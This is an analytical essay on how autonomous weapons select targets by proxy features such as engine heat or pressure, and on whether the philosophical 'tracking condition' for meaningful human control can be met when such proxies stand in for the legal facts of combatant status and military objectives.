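# Morally relevant reasons and proxy features in machine target selection

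## How weapons recognise targets and what makes a target lawful

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. It fires when its sensor readings match a pattern that its designers stored beforehand, such as a weight, a heat signature, a sound or a radar echo. Lawyers and moral philosophers instead ask whether a person is a combatant or has surrendered, and whether an object serves a military purpose. Facts like these, which count for or against an attack, are morally relevant reasons. The weapon relies on proxy features, which are measurable features that stand in for the property that matters because the two tend to occur together.

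*Target Profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for controls on weapons, describes a weapon that attacks anything giving off the heat of a vehicle engine. A commander who wants to destroy enemy armoured vehicles releases it over the area where they are driving. The weapon does what the commander wants if no other vehicles are on the roads, but if there are buses and farm lorries, it attacks them too, because their engines also give off heat. Even when it hits a tank, it is triggered by heat, which is nobody's reason for destroying a tank. Does such a weapon respond to the commander's reason at all, or do its attacks merely match what the commander wants as long as the only hot vehicles are the intended targets?

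### From sensor to force

Most weapons do not raise this problem. A gunner who shells a crossroads has judged that the target is there and has chosen the place and time. The shell needs no description of the target, so the gunner can fire at anything that has a location. The strike can still go wrong through bad intelligence or a mechanical fault, but a person decided that force should land there and then. Article 36 calls this applying force to a "where and when", and contrasts it with weapons that apply force to a "what". With the latter, the commander chooses only the area and period in which the weapon will operate, and the sensors determine the exact place and moment of the strike.

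Some guided missiles fall between the two. An operator picks one radar return on a screen and the missile follows it. Nobody knows in advance exactly where the missile will strike, but a person has chosen that signal.

In a weapon that applies force to a "what", a sensor produces data about the surroundings, and a mechanism or computer compares the data with a set of conditions called the target profile. If the data satisfy the conditions, the weapon applies force without a person looking at the data first. Article 36 calls this the sensor-analysis-force process. A person or object triggers the weapon when its signature, the pattern of data it produces in the sensor, falls within the target profile.

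A landmine shows the whole sequence in a simple form. In a common type of anti-personnel mine, a pressure plate rests on a spring. When a load of more than about 10 kilograms presses on the plate, the spring gives way and the charge explodes. The plate is the sensor and the stiffness of the spring is the analysis. Treaties define an anti-personnel mine as a device designed to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person. But the spring responds only to pressure, so a child, a goat or a cart will set off the mine just as an enemy soldier would.

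An anti-vehicle mine can use the same mechanism with a stiffer setting, about 150 kilograms, and a bigger charge. People who weigh less than that can still set it off, because the mine responds to momentary pressure and a moving body presses much harder than a standing one. In 2001 the charity Landmine Action published measurements by sports scientists at Loughborough University. Article 36 reports that, according to these measurements, a person jumping down from the back of a light goods vehicle or a child skipping could exert enough pressure to detonate an anti-vehicle mine. Some fuzes are even more sensitive. In the podcast *Target profiles and labels*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) discussed anti-vehicle mines that need perhaps 30 or 50 kilograms, which an adult would set off by walking on them.

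Diplomats have negotiated about target profiles for decades without using the term. When states argued over "sensitive fuzes" and over devices that make an anti-vehicle mine explode if somebody tampers with it, they were arguing about how similar an anti-vehicle mine's target profile may be to that of an anti-personnel mine.

Other weapons use richer signals. Some anti-armour munitions, such as the SMArt 155 and the BONUS, detect objects whose heat and shape fit those of armoured fighting vehicles. Article 36 quotes a discussion of these two munitions from a legal commentary on the cluster munitions treaty, edited by Gro Nystuen and Stuart Casey-Maslen. According to the commentary, it is not known what analysis has been done of how those profiles compare with those of objects in ordinary civilian use. An attack on an area full of military vehicles in a desert is therefore, in its view, more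 likely to be lawful than the same attack in a populated district.

Some torpedoes and other anti-ship weapons detect targets by sound. If the target profile is a recording of one warship, very little else will match it. Missile-defence systems combine a radar signature with speed and direction, which is sensible because few harmless objects fly straight at a warship as fast as a missile does. Even so, Minor and colleagues point out that such systems have mistakenly fired on civilian aircraft because they fit the profile. Loitering munitions circle over an area, sometimes for a long time, and dive on anything that shows a particular radar signature.

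In each of these cases, the set of things the user means to hit is distinct from the set of things that match the target profile. The two sets overlap, sometimes almost completely, but the weapon cannot distinguish intended matches from unintended ones. A designer can reduce the number of matches by narrowing the profile, but the weapon will then fail to recognise real targets whose signatures differ slightly from it. A broader profile catches more real targets, along with more of everything else.

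How much harm the mismatch does depends on where the weapon operates. Suppose the engine-heat weapon has one shot and attacks the first hot engine it comes across, and every vehicle in the area is equally likely to be first. If there are five armoured vehicles and no others, it is certain to hit armour. If there are also fifteen civilian vehicles, the same weapon has only a one in four chance of hitting armour. This is why Article 36 wants commanders to know everything that falls within a profile, including what they do not mean to hit. A manufacturer who tested the heat sensor only on armoured vehicles and then told commanders that the weapon targets armoured vehicles would be telling them something false.

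### Weapons that fire and software that advises

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an October 2025 position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a mandate to promote the law of armed conflict, uses the broad definition of an autonomous weapon given above. The definition includes mines, though they are unsophisticated, as well as sensor-fuzed munitions, certain loitering munitions and the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles. It does not require artificial intelligence, and it excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has chosen.

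Not every government accepts such a wide definition. Article 36 records that France and Germany told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that the discussion should be about "fully autonomous" weapons, which did not yet exist. Switzerland replied, in effect, that a weapon can be very simple in design and still highly autonomous in the functions that matter. The Swiss view is more useful for the question about proxies, because a weapon triggered by a spring and one triggered by a neural network both attack when they detect a signature, without anybody checking what produced it, even though they differ enormously in what they can distinguish.

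A decision-support system is software that recommends targets to people but does not itself apply force. For example, a program might search phone records and list suspected fighters for an analyst to review. The ICRC leaves such tools out of its paper on weapons. They too rely on proxy features, because they list people whose records fit a pattern. With these tools, however, a person decides whether to attack after the program finds a match, and can consider facts the program never had or refuse.

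According to the ICRC, armed forces have so far typically used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can call off the attack. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they caused led states to ban anti-personnel mines. The ICRC sees these limits loosening as militaries invest in swarms, in AI for targeting, and in weapons for a wider range of targets and situations.

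### The facts on which lawfulness turns

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and governs international armed conflicts. Its basic rule, called distinction, requires the warring parties to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives.

Combatants are members of the armed forces of a party to the conflict, with a few exceptions such as medical staff and chaplains. The treaty defines armed forces as organised groups under a command that is responsible to that party for what its subordinates do. Combatant status therefore comes from a person's place in an organisation. A soldier is still a combatant when off duty and asleep in a tent, and carrying a rifle to protect a flock does not make a farmer one.

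Everyone else is a civilian, and an attacker may not target civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. The treaty does not spell out what a direct part is. Nils Melzer, in *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, guidance that the ICRC published in 2009 after five years of expert meetings, proposes three tests, and an act must pass all of them:

- Threshold of harm: the act must be likely to damage the military operations or capacity of a party, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that have protection from direct attack.
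- Direct causation: the harm must follow in one causal step from the act, or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
- Belligerent nexus: the specific design of the act must be to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

The guidance is the ICRC's own reading of the law and binds no state, but it shows that neither a person's distance from the fighting nor the visible effect of their actions settles whether they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Someone who cooks for soldiers at the front line takes only an indirect part, while someone who attacks from far away with a remote-controlled aircraft takes a direct one. Melzer describes a crowd of refugees blocking a road that an army urgently needs. They hamper the army, but they keep their protection because their flight is not designed to help the other side. Civilians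 who block the same road to hold up government troops while insurgents withdraw lose that protection, although an overhead camera could record much the same picture in both cases.

Melzer treats belligerent nexus as a matter of the act's objective purpose, as shown by its design, rather than the person's state of mind. The experts at the meetings agreed almost unanimously that nobody can determine a civilian's private motives during an operation. States of mind still matter in marginal cases. A driver who does not know that the vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb remains protected. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base is directly participating in hostilities if the theft is meant to help the enemy, but not if it is for personal gain. Role also matters under the guidance in wars against non-state armed groups, where members whose continuous function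 is to fight lose their protection for as long as they keep that function.

Combatants are lawful targets, but they too gain protection once they are *hors de combat* (French for "out of the fight"), which can happen within seconds. The treaty covers people held by the enemy, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people who cannot defend themselves because they are wounded, sick or unconscious. All of them lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as *hors de combat*.

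For objects there is a double test. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The four routes differ a good deal in what an attacker has to find out:

- *Nature* covers things that are military in character. The Government of Canada's *Chapter 4*, on objects, lists weapons, equipment, vehicles and bases.
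- *Location* covers a place that matters because of where it is, such as a hill.
- *Use* covers what an object is doing now: a hotel counts while troops are living in it.
- *Purpose* covers what the enemy intends to do with it, for example a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. An article in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks*, from the centre for the law of war at West Point, identifies this as the most ambiguous of the four, since the attacker has to guess at intentions.

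The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) explains that the law recognises only military objectives and civilian objects, so objects often called "dual-use", such as power stations, do not form a third category. The law resembles a target profile in that one respect, since both sort objects into two groups. The difference is that a hotel can move from one legal category to the other overnight without any physical change.

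Under the treaty, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one, and an attacker who doubts whether a house, school or place of worship is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. Article 36 uses this to object to a popular proposal, a weapon that holds fire when it detects an ambulance. Engineers would have to list the sensor patterns of protected things, and anything without a listed pattern would get no benefit from the list. This would shift the burden on to civilians to look like civilians, although under the law the attacker needs grounds for treating them as anything else. The objection is strongest if commanders come to rely on such a feature. The feature could still spare some people if it were an extra precaution in an attack that was already lawful.

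An attack on a lawful target is lawful only if the attacker also takes precautions and does not cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

These categories mostly depend on things that sensors do not measure. Sensors register heat, light, movement, shape, weight, sound and radio waves. Combatant status depends on a person's role, and direct participation depends on conduct and its purpose. Surrender expresses an intention. Whether a hotel is a military objective depends on who is sleeping there and what their role is. Objects that are military by nature come closest to being an exception. A tank's shape follows from what it is built to do, so a profile of that shape comes close to the property itself. Even then, the heat from its engine does not show which army owns it.

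The ICRC concludes that judgements of legal status are contextual and qualitative, and that no one can reduce them to numerical values in a target profile. Its examples support this for the profiles that weapons use today. The argument is more limited than it may seem, because soldiers also start from physical signals. Their eyes receive only light, and they use a great deal of other knowledge to judge a person's status from it. The problem must therefore lie in what a weapon does with physical signals, not simply in the fact that it starts from them. Explaining that problem requires distinguishing several things that the word "indicator" covers.

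### Property, sign, evidence and correlate

The *property* is the fact on which lawfulness turns: that this person belongs to the enemy's forces, or that this building houses troops.

A *conventional sign* is a mark whose meaning is set by rule or agreement, such as a uniform, a white flag or the red cross. A red cross on the roof of a vehicle means "ambulance" only because states agreed that it should, and somebody painted it there to tell others. The law protects such signs because people rely on them. The treaty forbids improper use of the red cross and killing an enemy by feigning civilian or other protected status. A sign can still be false or missing. An ambulance with mud over its markings, for example, is still an ambulance.

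*Evidence* is a fact about the particular case that gives an observer reason to believe the property is present, because the property would help to explain that fact. For example, if soldiers with rifles and packs climb into a truck at a barracks and it sets off towards the front, the best explanation is that it is carrying troops to the fighting. New information can undermine such evidence. If the observer learns that the men are actors making a film, the sight no longer supports that belief.

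A *mere correlate* is a feature that occurs with the property more often than by chance across some group of cases, but has no such explanatory link to the property in the case at hand. Engine heat is a correlate of being an enemy vehicle wherever most moving vehicles belong to the enemy. But the heat comes from the running engine, and would be the same if the vehicle were delivering bread.

A statistician may count anything that raises the probability of a hypothesis as evidence for it, including correlates. That use of the word is legitimate and compatible with the narrower sense used here, but a sensor reading may raise the probability only when combined with other knowledge. If 95 out of 100 troop trucks on a certain road have hot engines, and so do 95 out of 100 civilian trucks, a hot engine distinguishes running trucks from parked ones but not troop trucks from civilian ones. In a stretch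 of desert that civilians have left, the same reading is good evidence of an enemy vehicle for someone who knows that they have left. It becomes evidence there because of the commander's knowledge of the area, which the weapon does not contain.

A *proxy feature* is whatever the designer puts into the profile in place of the property, and it can be any of the other three things. A weapon that looked for uniforms would use a sign as its proxy, and a weapon that looks for hot engines uses a correlate. Knowing that a weapon uses proxies therefore does not establish what kind they are or how good they are.

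A single truck illustrates all four. One of the ICRC's examples is a civilian vehicle that an army temporarily requisitions to take soldiers to the front. Suppose an army does this with a truck on Monday and returns it to its owner on Tuesday.

| | Monday: soldiers to the front | Tuesday: the owner moves furniture |
|---|---|---|
| Property | In military use, and so a military objective if destroying it offers a definite advantage | Civilian object |
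| Conventional sign | Army markings on the doors | Army markings, until somebody paints over them |
| Evidence | A drone crew watched a platoon climb in | The crew watched a family load a wardrobe |
| Correlate | Hot diesel engine, long wheelbase, main road east | Hot diesel engine, long wheelbase, main road east |

Only the top row determines whether an attack is lawful. The evidence changes with it, provided someone is there to collect it. The sign changes later, and the correlates stay the same. A weapon with a target profile made up of the bottom row would therefore treat the two days alike. The ICRC similarly notes that a weapon designed to strike utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers runs a high risk of striking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

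The case is harder when the truck carries ammunition, because the truck and its driver can differ in status. Melzer says that a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly participating directly in hostilities, and so loses protection for the time being. If the same civilian drives the same load from a factory to a port, for shipment to a storehouse in the war zone, the truck is still a military objective but the driver is not a lawful target. An attacker who wants to destroy the truck must then count the driver's probable death as civilian harm and weigh it against the military advantage. The weight on the axles and the heat from the engine could be the same on both journeys, but each trip has a different place in the military operation. A person would learn this from the route, the timing and reports about the fighting.

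Engineers could try to build some of this in. Article 36 accepts that future target profiles might take account of earlier sensor data and some features of the context. A system that had followed the truck from the barracks would have something closer to evidence than a heat reading is. It is disputed whether detecting enough correlates ever amounts to having evidence, or to responding to the property itself.

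### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), which already raised concerns about indicators. The paper was a reply to a 2011 British Ministry of Defence doctrine note, which held that it would be only a small technical step from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors. The ministry thought a degree of autonomous operation "probably achievable now" where targets were easy to distinguish and there was little clutter around them. Article 36 warned that certain "indicators" of a valid target would come to make automatic attack acceptable, though nobody had laid down how to define the indicators or the surroundings. It called instead for meaningful human control over every individual attack. People planning an attack should have adequate information, including why any specific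 object has been suggested as a target; a human operator should take a positive action to start it; and those responsible should be accountable for the outcome. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits Article 36 with the term, though officials and campaigners had earlier spoken of plain "human control". It also observes that people soon dropped the words "over individual attacks", which made it unclear what was to be controlled. The phrase now generally means that people, not machines, must remain in control of and responsible for decisions to use force. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, criticises all three elements of Article 36's proposal. She argues that the law already requires the information, that a compulsory human action removes the advantage of autonomy, and that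 accountability after the event has no effect on how the weapon behaves. Her last objection implies that control should affect the system's behaviour. Philosophers have tried to capture a similar idea with the tracking condition, which requires that behaviour to vary with the relevant human moral reasons and with the facts that bear on them.

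## The requirement that a weapon track human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the fullest account of the tracking condition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They tried to say what meaningful human control requires in terms that engineers could design for. They thought a person's presence was not enough, because that person might only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They also thought a deliberate act that helped cause the attack was not enough if the person did not understand what the weapon could do. So they drew on work on free will, where philosophers have long asked what kind of control makes people responsible for their actions.

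### Guidance control

The requirement builds on a theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. The theory is compatibilist, meaning it holds that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes. This matters for weapons because, if responsibility depended on a special human power to escape causation, handing a decision to a machine would automatically remove responsibility.

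Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action when they have guidance control over it. This means that the process leading to the action responds to reasons and is the person's own.

A process responds to reasons if it can lead the person to recognise strong reasons for or against acting, and to act on them, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street in need of rescue may accept that there is good reason to help, yet stay indoors. The phobia would keep them inside however strong the reason was, so they lack guidance control. On this theory, guidance control depends on how the actual process is disposed to work, and does not require that the person could have brought about different circumstances.

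The process is the person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. They must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to those effects. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because they chose to rely on it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons are another person's.

Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory by treating a weapon, its operators and its interfaces as parts of the process through which people act. A commander who releases the engine-heat weapon, for example, leaves part of the decision to it. We can then ask whether the whole process, including the weapon, responds to the reasons for and against the attack.

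### Tracking facts and tracking reasons

To make "responds" more precise, they borrow from Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. You go to make coffee, and while you are away, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to last year's final between the same two players. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, and turn off the television, sure that he has won. Play later resumes and he does win. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know that he had won.

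Nozick's explanation is that your belief did not follow the truth. For a person to know something, it must be true and they must believe it, and two further conditions must hold:

- If it were not true, the person would not believe it.
- If it were true, the person would believe it.

These are subjunctive conditionals, which describe what would happen in situations that may never arise. The television viewer fails the first, because they would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. A thermometer satisfies it, because the mercury would have stood lower if the room had been colder.

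Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a military system that reports whether there are children at a target. The system tracks that fact if it would report children if they were there and would not report them if they were absent. They also require the system to track the moral reasons of the relevant people and to change its behaviour when those reasons change. In their example, the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives instead of children. This gives the attacker a different reason, so the system's behaviour should change too.

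In that example, the reasons change because the facts at the target change. Reasons can also change without any change that the weapon can detect. Suppose that an hour after a commander releases the engine-heat weapon, the tank crews radio that they are surrendering. The commander now has a decisive reason not to attack them, but their engines are as hot as before. The weapon can respond to this change only if the commander can recall it, so a radio link would help more here than a better heat sensor.

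Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. They compare a weapon that fails this condition, even an efficient one that serves a worthy goal, to a person acting under the influence of drugs, because a human mind causes the behaviour without rationally controlling it. In a footnote, they add that the machine does not need a general capacity for moral understanding. It has to behave differently towards an ambulance, but it need not understand why ambulances are protected. There is a separate dispute about whether behaviour that varies in the right way amounts to responding to a reason.

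The account pairs tracking with a tracing condition. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

### The test applied to engine heat

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not write the test out for a particular weapon, but it is easy to do so for the rule that attackers may strike only military objectives:

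- Restraint: if the object were not a military objective, the weapon would not engage it.
- Engagement: if the object were a military objective, the weapon would engage it.

Restraint means that the weapon would not engage the object if the object were not a military objective (¬M □→ ¬E), and engagement means that the weapon would engage the object if it were one (M □→ E). Here M stands for "the object is a military objective", E for "the weapon engages it", and □→ for "if it were the case that ..., it would be the case that ...".

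Suppose the engine-heat weapon has just destroyed a tank on a road with five armoured vehicles and fifteen buses and lorries. If the vehicle in that spot had not been a military objective, it would probably have been a bus or lorry with a hot engine, and the weapon would have struck it. The weapon therefore fails on restraint even though this strike hit a tank. It fails in the same way with the truck that the army requisitions for a day.

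The weapon also fails to engage some military objectives. A tank parked under trees since dawn is still a military objective, but its engine is cold, so the weapon will pass over it. This kind of failure is usually less serious, since holding fire seldom wrongs anybody. A commander who only wants to stop moving vehicles may not mind it at all.

Restraint holds when the same weapon is used in a desert that civilians have left. If the vehicle it struck had not been enemy armour, there would have been no vehicle there to hit. The sensor and target profile are the same, so the difference lies entirely in the surroundings.

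Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of result. They say that designers can achieve tracking by changing the environment as well as the machine, for instance by giving self-driving cars their own lanes if the cars cannot deal safely with cyclists. Tracking also depends on what the users know. A footnote describes a fuel gauge that always shows 10 per cent more fuel than is in the tank. The gauge tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that does not. Similarly, the engine-heat weapon might be part of a system that tracks the commander's reasons if the commander knows exactly what is on the road, but not if the commander thinks the weapon detects tanks.

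*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which applies the account to swarms in crisis management, gives the designer two tasks, deciding which moral reasons are relevant and then including sensors for the facts those reasons depend on. The engine-heat weapon fails at the second task.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) reach a similar verdict on the robotic weapons of their day. To follow the law, these weapons would have to distinguish civilians who are apparently taking part in armed resistance from other civilians, in surroundings that keep changing. They conclude that a weapon that starts attacks in such surroundings without supervision is not under meaningful human control, but they leave open the possibility that future weapons could be, given better technology and institutions and the right kind of operation.

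### Three stories about tracking the wrong thing

The paper illustrates failures of tracking with a missile, some tanks and some dogs. None of the three shows quite what it seems to.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set their missile story in the Falklands War of 1982. According to them, Goalkeeper, an automatic gun that defends ships, classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because it was French, although Argentina had fired it. The system responded to a type of missile that allies usually have, but the commanders cared about who was attacking them. The paper gives no source for the incident. Argentine Exocets did hit British ships, but the Royal Navy seems to have fitted Goalkeeper only after the war, in which case the incident cannot have happened as described.

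Without the Exocet story, the paper has no example of a weapon failing to track human reasons in combat. The distinction the story was meant to illustrate is still sound, since a missile's country of manufacture is only a correlate of which side is using it, and the correlation breaks down when both sides buy from the same maker. There are real cases, such as missile-defence systems that have fired on civilian aircraft, but those systems fired when they should not have, whereas the Exocet story is about a failure to engage.

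In the tank story, a machine-learning system trained to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones learns to distinguish cloudy skies from clear ones instead, because most of the pictures of enemy tanks had clouds in them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that this "allegedly" happened, and cite a 2006 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI and global risk, not a report of an experiment. People have told the story for decades in conflicting versions, and nobody seems to have traced it to a documented test. It is best treated as a parable that explains what a shortcut is, not as evidence that any military system has learned one. Such evidence has to come from measurements on military images.

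In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a simple classifier to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. They used 20 hand-picked training images in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

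Ribeiro and colleagues made the husky-wolf classifier bad on purpose, to find out whether people would notice. The 2018 paper instead presents the classifier's reliance on snow as a discovery, made after the system had learned to classify new pictures "unfailingly". In the experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students then saw the same images again with an explanation that marked the parts of each picture that had led to the prediction.

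| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier to work in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment therefore cannot show how often classifiers pick up shortcuts when nobody plants them. It still illustrates the tracking test, since this classifier would label a husky a wolf if it stood in snow. It is also relevant to the demand that tracking be verifiable, because more than a third of the 27 trained students trusted the classifier even when shown both of its mistakes, although the sample is small.

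The same study contains a better example, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not use. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on a collection of newsgroup posts to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right 94.0 per cent of the time on held-out posts from that collection, but only 57.3 per cent of the time on 819 new web pages on each subject, where guessing would have given 50. The posts contained header information and authors' names that indicated the subject within the collection but not elsewhere. When the researchers removed many of these features by hand and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6 per cent on the original collection and rose to 69.0 per cent on the new pages. Anyone who chose between the two versions by their scores on the original collection would have picked the one that tracked the subject less well. Nobody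 had planted those cues, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with the same fault.

### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires a system to follow human reasons, but does not specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system need not always follow its operator if it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers. A weapon that did not carry out an order to fire on a hospital could still be under meaningful human control, because it would be following the reasons of the people who wrote the law. Which reasons count depends on the system, the chain of command and the circumstances.

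They imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, in an unlawful attack that succeeds. Oddly, they conclude that the weapon satisfies the tracking condition, because it responded to the reasons of the person who deployed it, even though those reasons were bad. In their view, meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good. That position is reasonable and makes clear who is to blame, but it is harder to reconcile with a definition that refers to the moral reasons *relevant in the circumstances*, since those surely include the reasons against an unlawful attack.

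Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, traces the difficulty to an ambiguity in the word "reason". A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is the belief and desire on which somebody acts. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly thinks it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but not the normative reason she supposes. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons, because theories like Fischer and Ravizza's do. Addicts act on powerful motivating reasons but lack the ability to act on the good reasons they have to stop.

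The difference matters for proxies. If the commander wrongly believes that there are no civilians on the road, the engine-heat weapon does what the commander wants, and on the motivating reading it tracks the commander's reasons. On Veluwenkamp's reading it does not, because the buses on the road carry civilians, and that counts against attacking them. His reading would also reverse the verdict on the deliberate unlawful attack. It seems better for weapons, since the people in the buses are in danger whatever the commander believes.

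Veluwenkamp himself points out a problem with moving away from motivating reasons. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If so, the commander and the designer have the same reasons, and we cannot tell who is responsible for what a weapon does by finding that it tracks the right ones. He sees three possible responses: denying that all reasons are agent-neutral, returning to motivating reasons, or, as he prefers, using tracing instead of tracking to assign responsibility.

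Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, offer another answer. They argue that people have many of their reasons because of the roles they occupy. A supervisor, for example, has duties to particular students. A system that follows such reasons therefore follows the reasons of a particular person. Their example is a software secretary, but armies also have many defined roles, and the duty to take precautions in an attack falls on those who plan and decide on it. They concede that their account applies only where somebody occupies such a role.

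Reasons also differ in how close they are to the act. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) give the example of a car that is about to steer right. The driver may intend to leave the motorway as part of a plan to get home and sleep well, with the further goal of doing well at work. Near ("proximal") reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to the act than distant ("distal") ones. The paper suggests a simple rule, that the car should act on the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. If a driver takes the wheel and then fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car should retake control, because her wish to drive conflicts with her more distant reason to arrive safely.

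For the engine-heat weapon, the near reason is to destroy the vehicle ahead, and the distant reasons are to stop the enemy's advance and to spare civilians. The weapon cannot apply the rule because it cannot detect when these reasons conflict.

In an army, the distant reasons often belong to people far from the weapon. *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) describes a pilot who bombs a military compound through cloud at night. Other people have chosen the target, checked it and estimated the harm to civilians. The pilot flies to the right area and authorises the release of satellite-guided bombs without seeing what they will hit. Umbrello concludes that it is a mistake to look for meaningful control in the pilot alone, because the decision is spread across the organisation. If the planners' reasons count, a weapon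 can more easily qualify as tracking somebody's reasons, but those reasons depend on facts that may change after the briefing.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a problem for all these proposals. Reasons often do not single out one best action, and no common unit exists for weighing them. An officer facing a mutiny might reasonably negotiate or punish, and no calculation shows which is right. If the reasons do not settle what to do, it is unclear what behaviour would count as tracking them. The problem is less pressing for restraint, because a bus full of civilians going about their business is not a lawful target. It is serious for the rule against excessive civilian harm, under which commanders must weigh lives against military advantage.

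### Which situations the test covers

Even when people agree whose reasons count, they can't apply the test until they decide which situations to consider. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a wolf detector must identify the animal correctly in "a great variety of possible worlds", and mention snow and green vegetation. Elsewhere they ask for responsiveness on a sufficient number of occasions, and say that users may need to set a reasonable threshold for reliability. But a threshold sets only how often the system must be right, not which occasions to count.

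Suppose the engine-heat weapon always hits armour in the empty desert but does so only one time in four on the mixed road. It is right 92.5 per cent of the time if nine out of ten of the situations considered are in the desert, and 62.5 per cent of the time if half are. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the weapon passes in the first case and fails in the second. If the test covered every physically possible situation, no classifier would pass, and neither would a human soldier, since a good enough disguise could fool one.

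Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, offer a partial remedy. Makers of self-driving cars already specify an operational design domain, the road and weather conditions in which the car is meant to drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to also specify a *moral* operational design domain, covering where the system ought to operate as well as where it can. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partly automated driving, adds that control and responsibility should pass properly to a person when the system leaves that domain.

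For a weapon, somebody would at least have to write the domain down. A commander could then check whether "desert, no civilian traffic, next two hours" described where the weapon was going. Handing over control is harder, because something has to detect that the weapon has left its domain. If a bus drives into the area, the weapon is no longer in its domain, but the heat sensor registers the bus only as another target. The proposal also does not settle how wide the domain must be before staying inside it counts as tracking, or whether it has to include situations an enemy creates on purpose, such as a heater hidden in an empty farm cart.

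## Whether reliable correlation counts as responding to a reason

The engine-heat weapon fails the tracking test on a mixed road and passes it in an empty desert, although nothing inside the weapon has changed. A critic could object that it responds to no human reason in either place, because all it ever responds to is heat. In steps, the objection is this:

1. A weapon is under meaningful human control only if its attacks respond to the reasons for and against them.
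2. Those reasons are facts about status, conduct and function, for example that a person has surrendered or that a building houses troops.
3. Whether the weapon attacks depends on signatures, not on those facts.
4. Depending on a correlate of a fact is not responding to that fact.
5. Therefore the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, and it applies to every weapon with a target profile, however accurate it is, from a landmine to a missile that recognises tanks with a neural network. The argument depends mostly on premise 4, but the other premises are open to question too.

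### Control, reasons and signatures

The tracking condition applies to the whole process through which people act. Someone might reject premise 1 on the grounds that an autonomous weapon is only a tool, like a bullet, which doesn't have to respond to reasons because the soldier who fires it does. But the soldier chooses whom to shoot before firing, whereas part of the choice is still open when a commander releases the engine-heat weapon.

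Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines an arrow with stabilisers that bring it back to the line the archer chose. No human controls the arrow in flight, but it still operates in keeping with human intent. That seems right for an arrow that only corrects its path, but an arrow that also picked its own target would need a separate argument.

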